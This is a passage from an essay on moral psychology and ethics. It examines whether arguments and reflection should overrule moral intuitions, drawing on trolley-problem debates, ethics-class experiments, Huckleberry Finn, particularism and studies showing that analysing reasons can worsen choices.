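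Horne and colleagues' participants and the philosophers both adjusted a principle to fit the cases they had just considered. We call this learning in the participants and bias in the philosophers because the philosophers all saw the same cases, and the order affected which principles they ended up with. Horne and colleagues did not vary the order. If their participants had gone on to judge the bystander at the switch, they might have lowered their opinion of the principle less, or raised it again.

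### Reasoning with other people

Nearly everyone in these experiments reasoned alone, which may be when people reason worst. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argued that reasoning evolved for arguing with others, both to find reasons that will convince them and to judge whether their reasons should convince us. On this view, people collect arguments for their own side because they are trying to persuade others, who can make the opposing case themselves. People judge others' arguments more strictly than their own, so a discussion between people who disagree can expose mistakes that each of them would miss alone.

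Their best evidence comes from logic puzzles. In one, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards you must turn over to check that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose E, often along with the 4. The right answer is E and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that about one in ten students working alone solved a puzzle of this type, compared with three-quarters of small groups.

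Moral disagreements seldom have an answer that everyone recognises once someone explains it. The closest thing to such an answer is a contradiction, such as believing that one should never kill one person to save five while approving of the bystander who does so in the trolley problem. Discussion may therefore help people find inconsistencies more than it helps them agree on which belief to give up.

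Mercier and Sperber agree with Haidt that people reasoning alone tend to favour their own side, but they disagree with him about how arguments affect listeners. Haidt thinks arguments work by triggering new intuitions in listeners, while Mercier and Sperber think listeners can tell good arguments from bad ones and be moved by the good ones. Herec and colleagues' results favour Haidt's view on this point, since a strong argument was hardly more effective than a weak one. But the students in their study read a single argument and could not respond to it. A student who thought the real problem was the risk to Julie and Mark's relationship could not raise that objection and get a reply.

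Evidence from discussions outside the laboratory is mixed. On the Reddit forum Change My View, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Those who post about social and moral issues are not easily persuaded, although discussions with more evidence are more likely to change their minds. People who post there are presumably more open to persuasion than most, since they ask to be challenged.

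Merely expecting to give reasons to someone may also help. Fine describes an experiment by Jennifer Lerner, Julie Goldberg and Philip Tetlock in which some participants watched a film of a teenager being beaten. The film made them angry, and they then judged defendants in unrelated negligence cases more harshly than people who had seen a neutral film. Angry participants who expected to explain their judgements to a researcher did not show this effect. This was social pressure, as Haidt could point out, but it made people attend to the facts of the case instead of their anger, an effect he does not usually credit to reasoning.

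### Ethics classes

A university course gives people far more time to consider arguments than any of these experiments, and lets them discuss the arguments with others. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing reliance on intuition*, cite two meta-analyses, or combined analyses of many studies, that found average effects of 0.29 standard deviations for business ethics courses and 0.48 for science ethics courses. The outcomes included noticing ethical problems and giving the answers the profession considers appropriate, so some of the improvement may consist of learning the rules.

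Oktar and colleagues studied an introductory moral philosophy course at Princeton that had no official answers for students to learn. At the start and end of the semester, 137 students on the course and 62 other students rated the morality of practices such as eating meat, abortion and the death penalty on seven-point scales. They also rated how far each judgement rested on intuition or emotion, and how far on deliberation. Across the 12 controversies that the course covered, the philosophy students' moral ratings shifted by about a quarter of a point more, in either direction, than the other students' ratings. The philosophy students were also more likely to switch sides on an issue.

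The philosophy students said they now relied more on deliberation and less on intuition. Only the fall in reliance on intuition predicted changes of view, while students who relied more on deliberation became more confident. Oktar and colleagues suggest that arguments change people's minds mainly by making them doubt their intuitions. The link between relying less on intuition and changing views was strongest among students who had relied heavily on intuition to begin with, whereas on Haidt's account people with weak intuitions should be the easiest to persuade.

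This explanation is plausible but not well established. The students chose whether to take the course, although those who took it did not differ systematically from those who didn't in their initial views or thinking styles. The association between intuition and change was weak. It also depends on students knowing what their judgements rest on, and the paired stories about Frank, Evan and Dennis give us reason to doubt that they do. Oktar and colleagues also tried to test the explanation directly by having half the philosophy students reflect each week on how intuition can mislead. The reflection made little detectable difference, perhaps because the study was too small.

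We also cannot say whether the students' views improved. Musschenga (2009), in *Moral Intuitions, Moral Expertise and Moral Reasoning*, points out that we can compare intuitive and reasoned decisions only where we agree on what makes a decision good. If a hospital team agrees that a donor heart should go to the patient who needs it most, we can check afterwards whether intuition or reasoning was better at identifying that patient. We have no such agreement about most of the controversies in a philosophy course.

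People can also change their verdicts without changing what they do. Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested students' conduct in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020). They assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each student read an article, could watch a video, and attended a 50-minute discussion. In a later questionnaire, 43 per cent of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29 per cent of the charity group.

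The researchers then looked at 13,642 campus restaurant receipts from 495 of the students. Before the classes, 52 per cent of purchases of at least $4.99 contained meat in both groups. Afterwards the figure was 45 per cent in the meat group and still 52 per cent in the charity group. The researchers also tried to measure food choices with vouchers, but few students used them and there was no detectable effect.

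In a follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism, and half of them also watched a film with factory-farm footage. If emotion alone had caused the earlier study's result, the film should have made a large difference. Agreement that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37 to 54 per cent, with no difference between students who saw the film and those who did not. Among the 113 students whose receipts were available, the share of larger purchases that contained meat fell from 51 to 42 per cent, while it stayed constant among 226 students who had not taken part. The fall may have been greater among those who saw the film, but the sample was too small to be sure.

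These results are the strongest support for the view that moral argument can change conduct, and they are stronger than one would expect from Haidt's model. But they don't show that the argument itself caused the change. A student in a discussion group also learns that her classmates disapprove of factory farming and that her teacher takes vegetarianism seriously, which might be enough to put her off buying a burger through Haidt's fourth link. To separate the two influences, researchers could give some groups a good argument and others a bad one for the same conclusion, as Paxton and colleagues did, and then use receipts to compare what the students buy.

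## When should an argument overrule an intuition?

The students who bought less meat after a class on meat ethics may have been persuaded by an argument. That doesn't settle whether they should have been, since an argument can also lead people to give up sound judgements.

An argument has a strong claim to overrule an intuition when it shows that the intuition had a silly cause. Lenman imagines feeling uneasy when he hears that someone's brother often gives large sums to charity. When asked why, Lenman makes up a story about disliking righteous do-gooders. If he is sensible, he will change his mind when he learns that two psychologists have hypnotised him to feel disgust whenever he hears the word "often".

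With this discovery, Lenman has lost his only reason for thinking badly of the brother, and should stop unless he finds another. The brother could still be doing something wrong. He might, for example, be giving away money that his children need. Debunking arguments like this one give grounds for distrusting a judgement because of what caused it. Philosophers disagree about how many ordinary moral judgements such arguments undermine.

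### Singer on the footbridge

In *Ethics and Intuitions*, Singer (2005) tries to debunk the common judgment that pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong by tracing it to people's evolved reactions to violence at close quarters. Killing a stranger by throwing a railway switch has been possible for only a century or two, so the thought of it leaves us fairly calm. Singer argues that it makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago. He concludes that the minority who would push the man give the rational answer, because one death is a lesser tragedy than five.

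Singer claims that if we can explain why people judge the two cases differently without supposing that the cases differ morally, we have no reason to keep looking for a principle that justifies judging them differently. He calls it a fallacy to infer what is right from evolution, and recalls Darwin's amusement at a newspaper squib that credited him with proving that might is right.

His idea that the minority had reasoned their way to their answer came from early experiments by Joshua Greene and his colleagues, in which people who approved of such killings seemed to take longer to answer than people who condemned them. *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (Berker, 2009) cites a reanalysis of the response times that contradicts this. Greene conceded the point in *Notes on "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" by Selim Berker* (2010), which he circulated as work in progress.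 He relied instead on a 2008 experiment in which a distracting task slowed verdicts in favour of saving more lives but not verdicts against doing so. But the task did not reduce how often people chose to save more lives, and Bago and De Neys later found that most people who make that choice do so straight away.

Singer's argument could work without this evidence. If the judgment against pushing depends on something morally irrelevant, it hardly matters how long people take to reach the opposite judgment.

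### The argument in steps

Berker warns against three arguments for dismissing the verdict against pushing. Emotions may help people notice what matters, so we can't dismiss the verdict just because emotion produces it. We would need to know the right answer before we could call emotional reactions quick and sloppy approximations to the moral truth. People's ability to do mathematics presumably has an evolutionary basis, as does their preference for saving more lives, so we can't dismiss the verdict just because it evolved.

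He then reconstructs what he considers the better argument. Here it is for the footbridge case, with some premises written out that his version leaves unstated:

1. People reject the push and accept the switch because pushing harms the victim in an up-close, personal way.
2. It makes no moral difference whether a harm is up close and personal.
3. We should not trust a judgement that depends on something that makes no moral difference.
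4. So we should not trust the judgement that pushing is wrong.
5. The judgement that we should save the greater number has no comparable fault.
6. So we should save the greater number, even by pushing.

The first premise is for psychologists to test. Greene and his colleagues originally counted a harm as personal if the agent starts a new threat that causes serious bodily harm to a particular person. Kamm had already described a case that counts against this definition. A trolley is heading for five people on a giant turntable. You can push the turntable to move them out of the way, but it will hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks you may push it, even though the harm is personal by this definition. Greene now agrees that the definition was wrong.

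Greene and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing moral buttons*, suggested a better candidate, personal force. An agent uses personal force when his own muscles generate the force that hits the victim. It affected people's judgements independently of physical contact or distance, but only when the agent intended the harm. This is awkward for Singer, because many philosophers think that intention does matter morally. In the paired stories, people also judged Evan, who drops a man off the bridge with a lever, more harshly than Dennis, whose victim dies as a side effect, although neither man touches his victim.

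Berker adds that the researchers did not test some obvious cases, such as forcing the man off the bridge at knifepoint or tricking him into stepping backwards. Greene denies that these cases would refute the study. He is right if muscular force is only one influence among several, but Singer's argument works only if muscular force, or some equally irrelevant factor, explains the whole difference between the push and the switch. Berker also suspects that some people rejected the push because they doubted it would save the five. Greene has the stronger argument here, because he and his colleagues had asked people what they expected to happen, and allowing for their answers reduced the difference between the two cases by only about 10 per cent.

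Hardly anyone disputes the second premise, that closeness makes no moral difference. Cushman and Greene note that people tend to regard direct physical force as irrelevant even though their intuitions respond to it, and Berker thinks no reasonable philosopher would disagree. But the premise is itself a moral intuition. Berker concludes that the argument would be just as good or bad without its claims about brains, emotions and evolution.

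In his notes, Greene answers Berker with an example about juries. Research suggests that a defendant's race affects what juries decide in death-penalty cases. To conclude that some of these decisions are unfair, we must also assume that race ought to be irrelevant, which no study can establish. Greene says it would still be crazy to claim that the research contributes nothing to that conclusion. This seems right, and the example shows how a debunking argument can combine a finding about what influences a judgement with a moral view about what should influence it. It is only a partial answer to Berker, though, because the jury studies are about behaviour rather than the brain. Greene largely accepts this, and says that his case never rested on brain scans alone.

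Even if closeness explains why we judge the two cases differently, and shouldn't affect our judgment, we still have to decide which verdict to change. We could make the verdicts consistent by also condemning pulling the switch, as Thomson eventually did in the bystander's case. Perhaps our reaction to killing at close range is the one killing deserves, and distance dulls it. A man who feels sick at the thought of stabbing a prisoner but feels nothing when he orders an air strike should not necessarily trust the calmer response.

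The argument therefore depends heavily on the fifth premise, that the judgement in favour of saving more people has no comparable fault. Singer defends it by saying that this judgement does not come from our evolutionary past, since natural selection gave us no general love of humanity. Lenman doubts this, because kindness to anyone might, for example, have improved a person's reputation, or done our ancestors little harm because they seldom met outsiders. Berker points out that an opponent can also accuse the judgement of ignoring something relevant, such as the fact that the five and the one are separate people, each with a life to lose. The two sides would then be left with their original disagreement about whether numbers should settle the matter.

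### Problems that nobody has faced before

Greene's second argument doesn't require us to identify an irrelevant feature. He compares the moral brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are our gut reactions, which are efficient but inflexible, and the manual mode is slow, conscious reasoning. In a talk called *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*, Greene (2013) says that good moral judgement needs both.

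Greene (2014) argues that a fast reaction can work well only if genes, culture or personal experience have supplied it with the right information. When none of them has given us adequate experience with a problem, good instincts about it would be a "cognitive miracle", so he thinks we should rely less on our emotional responses to such problems and more on conscious reasoning. He treats disagreement as a warning sign. If two people agree on the facts but disagree about what to do, he argues, at least one of them has mistaken intuitions, and unless they can tell whose are mistaken, both should be less confident.

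It is hard to say which problems are unfamiliar in this sense. A chess master may have excellent intuitions about a position she has never seen. Whether someone's experience is adequate for a new case depends on how she extends it, and we rarely know that. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, thinks that Greene should abandon the notion of unfamiliarity. That may be too drastic, because some cases are clear. Nobody's upbringing prepared them to feel the difference between a policy that will harm two thousand people in three centuries and one that will harm three thousand.

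Greene also uses the principle to favour theories that judge acts by their consequences, because he argues that reasoning supports these theories while gut reactions support their rivals. This argument is much weaker. Dale and Gawronski note in *Brains, trains, and ethical claims* that many cognitive scientists reject the theory of moral judgement it relies on. If people often choose instantly to save the greater number, that choice is also a gut reaction, and Greene's warning applies equally to it.

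Railton (2017) gives a more hopeful account of intuition in *Moral Learning*. He starts with rats. When a rat that knows a maze reaches a fork, its brain briefly represents the way ahead along each path. While the rat rests, its brain replays routes it has taken and begins to construct shortcuts it has never tried. So learning from experience can prepare an animal for situations it has not met. Railton thinks that people similarly build models of other people and their actions, including whom an action is likely to help or harm, and that these models generate spontaneous moral judgements. A reaction to a strange case might then be an informed guess based on a lifetime of experience with people.

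If experience had taught someone that people willing to push others off bridges are dangerous, her aversion to the push would contain information, even if she couldn't explain it. Singer himself says we might not want to praise people capable of it, in case they do it again when it won't save anyone. But this explains why we should fear such people, and doesn't show that the push is wrong in the story, where it will save five lives.

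Railton uses informal polls of students to explore whether this sort of learning could explain the puzzling pattern of trolley verdicts. Such polls are a reasonable source of hypotheses, but they confirm them poorly because they can show that an explanation fits the students' verdicts without showing how the students reached them. A rival explanation, such as Mikhail's tacit legal rules, may fit the same verdicts.

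Railton's account also depends on feedback. A rat that takes the wrong path finds no food, but a slave owner who misjudges what he may do to other people can live comfortably for decades without any sign of a mistake, because the people he harms are in no position to object. Railton believes sympathy helps correct us by making harm to others vivid. If so, we should trust learned intuitions most where we have had to see and hear what our conduct does to others.

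### Confidence and cultivation

McMahan thinks no moral theory is well enough supported to require us to give up a compelling intuition. A valid argument shows only that we can't consistently accept its premises and reject its conclusion. If we are surer that the conclusion is false than that all the premises are true, we should reject a premise.

This is a good answer to someone who derives a repugnant conclusion from a general theory. It works less well against a debunking argument, which challenges our confidence in the intuition. Before Lenman learned about the hypnosis, he might have felt very sure that something was wrong with the brother, but his certainty would have been no reason to disbelieve the hypnotists. McMahan can accept this, because he too discounts intuitions that come from prejudice, self-interest or a religion the person has since given up. He also accepts that reflection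 can overturn judgements with deep biological roots. Natural selection presumably left us with little concern for other species, yet many people who have thought hard about their beliefs have concluded that our treatment of animals is unconscionable.

Hare offered a way to keep most intuitions without treating any of them as evidence. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles absorbed in their upbringing, which they would feel guilty about breaking. At the critical level, they ask what would best satisfy the preferences of everyone affected, counting each person's preferences equally. Hare imagined an all-knowing, unbiased archangel who could think critically about every decision. Human beings lack the time and knowledge, and are good at persuading themselves that whatever suits them is for the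 best. Hare therefore argued that they should use critical thinking mainly to choose which intuitions to cultivate in themselves and their children, and to decide what to do when those intuitions conflict.

On this view, we should teach surgeons to find killing a patient for his organs unthinkable, even if in some imaginary case the killing would be for the best. A surgeon who weighed it up case by case would sometimes get it wrong, and his patients would have good reason to stay away. Hare can thus explain why we recoil from the surgeon's case and why that reaction doesn't refute his theory.

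Someone who has absorbed the principle believes that killing the young man would wrong *him*. If she also accepts Hare's theory, she must regard this belief as a useful habit that could be mistaken in the case before her. People may not be able to hold both attitudes for long without weakening the habit. Hare's theory also settles nothing unless we already accept his standard for choosing between intuitions, and many of its critics think that what happens to the young man matters in a way that a sum of preferences leaves out.

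### Huckleberry Finn

The discussion so far has assumed that the explicit principle is more likely to be right than the intuition. In Mark Twain's novel, set in the American South before the Civil War, the boy Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping a slave to escape is theft. Jim's owner, Miss Watson, has never harmed Huck, and he is shocked that Jim plans to free his own children, who belong to a man Huck doesn't know. He decides to turn Jim in and sets off in a canoe. When two armed men ask whether his companion is white or black, he can't go through with it and says Jim is white. Afterwards he reproaches himself for being too weak to do right.

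The philosopher Jonathan Bennett made the episode famous among moral philosophers with *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). All Huck's explicit reasons favour turning Jim in, and only sympathy holds him back. Huck gives way to it without ever concluding that his principles are wrong. Bennett compares him with Heinrich Himmler, who acknowledged that his men might feel sympathy for the people they were murdering and praised them for overcoming it. Both had a bad morality that conflicted with sympathy, and it would have been far better if Himmler had given way to sympathy as Huck did. Sympathy can be narrow or fleeting, so Bennett doesn't recommend always following it. He thinks people should keep principles but check them against their sympathies and be ready to revise them.

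Nomy Arpaly, in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003), argues that Huck is moved by more than squeamishness. On the raft, Jim has told Huck about his own hopes and fears, and Huck has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, although he never puts this into words or concludes that slavery is wrong. On her reading, Huck responds to what makes it wrong to hand Jim over, and so he acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one.

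A neighbour of Miss Watson's could try to debunk Huck's reluctance much as Singer debunks ours. Huck feels it because Jim is close by and has been kind to him, and he might feel nothing for a runaway he had never met. Closeness makes no difference to whether a man may be enslaved. All of this could be true, and it would still be wrong to dismiss Huck's reluctance, because he learned what Jim is like by being close to him. So the third premise above, that we should not trust a judgement which depends on something irrelevant, needs a qualification. When an irrelevant feature affects a judgement by affecting what the person notices, the right response is to look just as carefully at the people who are far away.

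### The surgeon's case

Despite their disagreements, these philosophers would mostly accept that three questions help decide whether to trust an intuition: Does it vary with something irrelevant? Is its source reliable for this kind of case? Does it survive when the person knows all the facts? The questions apply to principles too. Huck's belief that Jim is property came from a society that profited from it, and it depended on not knowing, or not thinking about, what people such as Jim were like.

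To test whether people object only to the surgeon's cutting, suppose he operates from another room, using a robot. I see no reason to expect many people to approve, although someone should ask them. The young man has still refused, his body is still being used, and his doctor is still betraying him. On reflection, few people would call all of these facts irrelevant. The argument about personal force therefore gives us far more reason to doubt the verdict on the footbridge than the verdict on the surgeon. Even on the footbridge, it justifies discounting only the part of the condemnation that comes from the use of muscle.

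The second question is harder. McMahan finds that nearly all his students, from many cultures, condemn the transplant, although they have probably never thought about such a choice. He takes this as a sign that they did not learn the response, and guesses that it may be partly innate. Railton's account suggests that they might have learned it indirectly, from wide experience of trust, injury and people who use others. That experience should be a fairly good guide to real surgeons, but it is less clearly a guide to a surgeon who is certain to succeed and never be found out, because no one has encountered such a surgeon.

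If someone objects because patients would become afraid of hospitals, a guarantee of secrecy should change her mind, provided she believes it. Royzman and colleagues found that people often don't believe such guarantees, so if she still objects, it may only be because she is judging a more realistic case. But she may accept every detail and still object that the young man said no. More information about the outcome gives her no reason to drop that objection, because it doesn't depend on how the operation turns out. Someone who wants to overrule her needs an argument that his refusal doesn't matter, or doesn't matter enough, and pointing out that five is more than one is not such an argument.

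### Could anyone do without intuitions?

Overruling the verdict on the footbridge would be a local correction, and everyone in this dispute accepts corrections of that sort. Singer goes further. He says we can ignore all our ordinary moral judgements and do whatever has the best consequences, as long as we can give an argument for doing so. He bases that argument on an axiom of the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe. Singer calls this a "rational intuition". Lenman objects that it is still a substantive moral judgement, which Singer finds compelling but has not derived from anything else.

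Like his opponents, Singer uses a judgement about a particular case to support a general principle in his best-known argument. *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) starts from the judgement that a man who passes a drowning child ought to save her, even if he muddies his suit. *Is it reasonable to rely on intuition in ethics* (2015) describes how Singer uses this judgement to support a principle about preventing harm, and then uses the principle to argue that people should give far more to famine relief.

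Greene does not claim to have escaped intuition either. "Reason by itself doesn't have any ends, or goals," he told Harvard Magazine. He said it can check whether two things are consistent but can't make the decision. Greene (2016) describes his aim as a "double-wide reflective equilibrium", in which people take scientific knowledge about themselves into account when they revise their moral views. Hare came closest to trying to replace intuition completely, claiming to need only logic and the facts, but few philosophers now believe these are enough to show that everyone's preferences should count equally.

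Singer thinks we must separate the moral judgements that come from evolution and culture from those with a rational basis, or else become sceptics about morality. Berker replies that a judgement can belong to both groups, as mathematical judgements presumably do. Singer admits that it is not easy even to say what a rational basis for a moral judgement would be.

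## Can stating a moral skill in words distort or damage it?

Huckleberry Finn did better by acting on sympathy than he would have by following the principles he could state. Those principles were at fault, so a better upbringing might have corrected them. Some philosophers and psychologists worry more generally that people can lose or damage a moral skill by trying to put it into words, even if nobody has taught them anything false.

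### Losing a concept

The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985) that reflection can destroy ethical knowledge. His argument depends on what philosophers call thick concepts, such as "chaste" and "cowardly", which describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls a soldier cowardly means that he gave in to fear and that he behaved badly. Thin concepts, such as "right" and "good", evaluate an act without describing it.

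Williams imagined a society whose members hardly ever question their way of life and confidently use thick concepts such as chastity. He thought such people could have ethical knowledge. When they call a woman chaste, their belief is true, and they would give it up if they learned that she had behaved differently. Later they start to ask whether chastity is worth caring about, and some find that they can no longer use the word in earnest. Those people no longer know something they once knew, because they can't hold the belief without the concept, even though they have found no mistake about the woman. Williams doubted that judgements using thin concepts could replace this knowledge, because the facts do much more to settle who is cowardly than to settle what is right.

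He did not advise anyone to stop reflecting. He thought people could not return to an unreflective life by deciding to, and that they might gain a better understanding of themselves and their history in exchange for what they lost.

A critic can reply that these people never had the knowledge. Someone who stops calling Hans a Boche still knows he is German. She no longer believes he is cruel, but that was false, so she never knew it. People who give up the word "chaste" can still know who has slept with whom. If the word also implied, falsely, that unchaste women deserve to be shunned, reflection has removed an error.

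Williams partly accepted this. He thought that if the members of his society were claiming that chastity really is worth having, they would probably lack knowledge, because they had never considered what the claim implies. He preferred to see their judgements as part of a way of living, and not as making this claim. That is hard to accept when the judgements harm people. People who shun a woman as unchaste treat her as deserving it, whether or not they have ever thought about why.

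He had a stronger answer to the idea that we can keep the description and drop the evaluation. An outsider who sees no point in chastity may be unable to tell whether the word applies in a new case, such as a widow who flirts at her husband's funeral. To follow local usage, the outsider must at least imagine caring about what the locals care about. If so, people who stop caring may also stop noticing some of the differences the word used to mark.

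That is a loss if the differences mattered. Suppose a visitor persuades the people of a village that nobody can define honour, and they stop using the word. Much of what they called dishonourable may have been harmless, but they also used the word for betraying a confidence, and they may now be slower to notice when someone does this. Reflection doesn't always make people give up a thick concept, though. After learning that weeks of shelling can break a brave man, most people stop calling such a man "cowardly" but still use the word for others.

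### Can anyone write the rules down?

In *Virtue and Reason* (1979), John McDowell argued that moral competence does not consist of rules. However carefully a kind person wrote down her view of what kindness requires, she would eventually meet a case where she thought her rules gave the wrong answer. This could happen even if she had not changed her mind, because no formula could have expressed her view.

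McDowell uses an example from Wittgenstein to argue that a kind person can be consistent without following a rule. A pupil who has learned to add two writes 2, 4, 6 and so on correctly up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008, and insists that he is still doing the same thing. Everything he wrote up to 1,000 fits both our rule and his. If we repeat the instruction, he may interpret that in his own way too. Teaching works because most pupils find the same continuation natural. So even in arithmetic, a formula keeps people consistent only if they already share a sense of what counts as going on in the same way. This is a good reason not to assume that a consistent person must be consulting a rule, but it doesn't show that kindness has no rule, because adding two has one.

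The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended a more sweeping view, called particularism, in *Moral Reasons* (1993) and *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). He argues that a feature that counts in favour of one act may be irrelevant to another, or even count against it. If a man has borrowed a book from a friend, he normally has a reason to give it back to her. But if he learns that she stole it from a library, Dancy thinks he has no reason at all to return it to her, rather than a reason that the theft outweighs.

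We could amend the principle to say that people should return what they borrow from someone entitled to lend it. Particularists expect each amendment to have another exception, as the drafts about killing one person to save five did. But even many failed drafts do not prove that every draft will fail. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge also point out that if context changes what counts as a reason, a longer principle might describe how.

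The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, thought that people acquire ethical skill in the same way as other skills, such as driving. A learner driver changes gear at the speeds her instructor has told her. With practice she starts to listen to the engine, then to plan ahead, and in the end she slows down for a bend without deciding to. The brothers criticised Kohlberg for treating the ability to state universal principles as the highest stage of moral development, since in their view it belongs to an earlier one. They argued that if you ask an expert for his rules, you push him back to the level of a beginner, and he recites what he learned at school.

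They supported this with a test in which the chess master Julio Kaplan played at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers read aloud to him. He still held his own against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that an expert can play well while his deliberate thinking is busy with something else, though the test involved only one player. It does not suggest that explicit thinking would have harmed his play. Masters calculate at length when the clock allows, and they improve by analysing their games afterwards. They also find out when they have lost, whereas moral judgement often lacks such feedback. Julia Annas, who also compares virtue to a skill, expects learners to try to explain what they are doing.

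### Patterns without statements

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith answered the particularists in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn the word "right" from a limited number of examples and apply it to new cases in ways that others can follow. Two acts that are alike in every non-moral respect cannot differ in whether they are right. So if no pattern in the non-moral facts connected the right acts, a learner could only guess whether a new act was right. Since people do learn the word, there must be such a pattern.

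This is a strong argument against the view that right acts have nothing in common, but it is less effective against McDowell, who can say that only people with certain concerns can see the pattern. Someone who cares about suffering easily sees what cruel acts share, even though a list of their physical features might look like a jumble. Jackson and his colleagues can reply that she still gets from the facts to her verdict in some regular way. Both may be right, because a regularity can look arbitrary to anyone who doesn't share the concern behind it.

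People can recognise a pattern without being able to state it. Cullity observes in *Stupid Goodness* that we are much better at recognising a face than at describing the evidence we recognise it by. The shape of Fred's face is our reason for identifying him, but if asked, we can say little more than that he looks like Fred. Moral competence can be similar. A tactful guest may know which remark will end an awkward silence without being able to explain why it will work.

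If Churchland is right about how the guest stores the pattern, someone could in principle describe it by listing the strengths of all the connections in her brain. But nobody could learn tact from the list, or use it to find a counterexample. To examine a judgement, people need a statement short enough to apply to another case, and the argument from learning does not guarantee that one exists. An incomplete statement may still be useful, as Clark argued when he compared moral rules to signposts.

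Some judgements may not depend on a pattern across cases. Cullity cites a description of J. M. W. Turner pouring wet paint onto a drawing, then tearing, scratching and scrubbing at it until a detailed ship appeared. Cullity thinks Turner had reasons for what he did, because each change contributed to the effect of the whole, though he was famously bad at explaining himself. He was looking for what this picture needed, and other pictures might not have needed the same thing. Cullity thinks a parent's concern for how a child develops can be like this. A rule drawn from other children may be true of most of them but leave out what this child needs.

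### Jam, posters and dilemmas

Giving reasons may also make people's judgements worse. The best-known evidence is Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 students' opinions of strawberry jams with those of trained tasters. The students tried five jams that *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th, according to Psychology of Games' *Jam and Game Reviews* (2010). Before rating the jams, half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, and the others wrote down why they had chosen their university subject.

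The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* reports a correlation with the experts of 0.55 for students who had not analysed their reasons and 0.11 for those who had, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. In a second study, 243 students considered which courses to take. Students who analysed their reasons or evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither.

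Wilson and Schooler think this happens because people who search for reasons find the ones that are easy to put into words, and then judge by those. Someone trying to say why she likes a Monet may notice that its subject is only a haystack, and decide that she likes it less than she thought.

Agreement with experts is a doubtful test of whether someone has chosen well, since a student who prefers the jam ranked 44th is not making a mistake. The researchers conceded this in a follow-up, *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, 1993), which tested whether people were happy with what they chose. Forty-three women at the University of Virginia looked at two art posters (a Monet and a Van Gogh) and three humorous ones, such as a photograph of a cat on a rope, and could then take one home. Of the 21 who had not analysed their reasons, 20 chose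 an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. When an experimenter phoned about three and a half weeks later, the women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied on average. The measures included whether they had hung the poster up and what price they would want for it.

The poster study is small, and some of its researchers also worked on the jam study. Direct replications of the jam study are hard to find, a weakness in such a famous result. Its result may also have causes other than too much thinking. Most of the students tasted all five jams before writing about any, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. Five students in an early version wrote their reasons after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to show much. Students may also have matched their ratings to their written reasons because they thought the researchers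 would check.

Lack of vocabulary may be part of the problem. The experts had words for subtle differences between jams that the students mostly lacked. Wilson and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, while knowledgeable people did not. If the same holds in ethics, people with little practice in moral discussion are most at risk, and more practice might protect them.

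The results about choices of jam and posters are hard to apply to moral judgements. We can ask whether someone still likes her poster a month later, but lasting satisfaction with a moral view is no evidence that it is right, and no panel of moral experts has rankings that everyone accepts. The explanation for those results might still apply, because people who try to justify a moral judgement may also give too much weight to reasons that are easy to state. The paired stories about Frank, Evan and Dennis showed that some differences between cases are much easier to name than others.

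Thinking about reasons seems to make people give more weight to moral norms. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, tested this in three experiments with 165, 249 and 503 people. Each person judged 48 dilemmas, which were 12 stories in four versions. The versions varied whether acting would do more good than harm, and whether a norm prohibited the action or required it. The researchers used the pattern of answers to estimate sensitivity to norms on a scale from 0 to 1. People told to think of reasons scored higher than people told to trust their gut reactions in all three experiments, with 0.49 against 0.40 in the first, 0.62 against 0.56 in the second and 0.67 against 0.61 in the third.

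People in the third experiment who thought about their intuitions instead of their reasons showed no such increase, although they spent about as long on the task. So the effect seems to depend on what people think about, not just how long they think. The increase may have been an improvement, if looking for reasons reminded people of duties they would otherwise have neglected. Or they may have relied on norms because "killing is wrong" is easy to say, much as the students may have relied on whatever they could easily say about jam. We can't tell from the experiments which explanation is right. In dilemmas with the structure of the trolley problem, where a norm forbids an act that would do more good than harm, the instruction made no reliable difference to how often people approved of acting.

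### When explanations are owed

Cullity thinks that people can respond to a moral reason without being able to say what it is. He takes his title from *Paradise Lost*, where Satan is so struck by Eve's innocence that for a moment he is "stupidly good". He can't speak, but he admires what deserves admiration. To respond to a reason in this way, people must be sensitive to the fact that provides it, the situation must seem to them to call for a certain response, and both must guide what they do. Huck Finn meets these conditions even though he believes he ought to turn Jim in.

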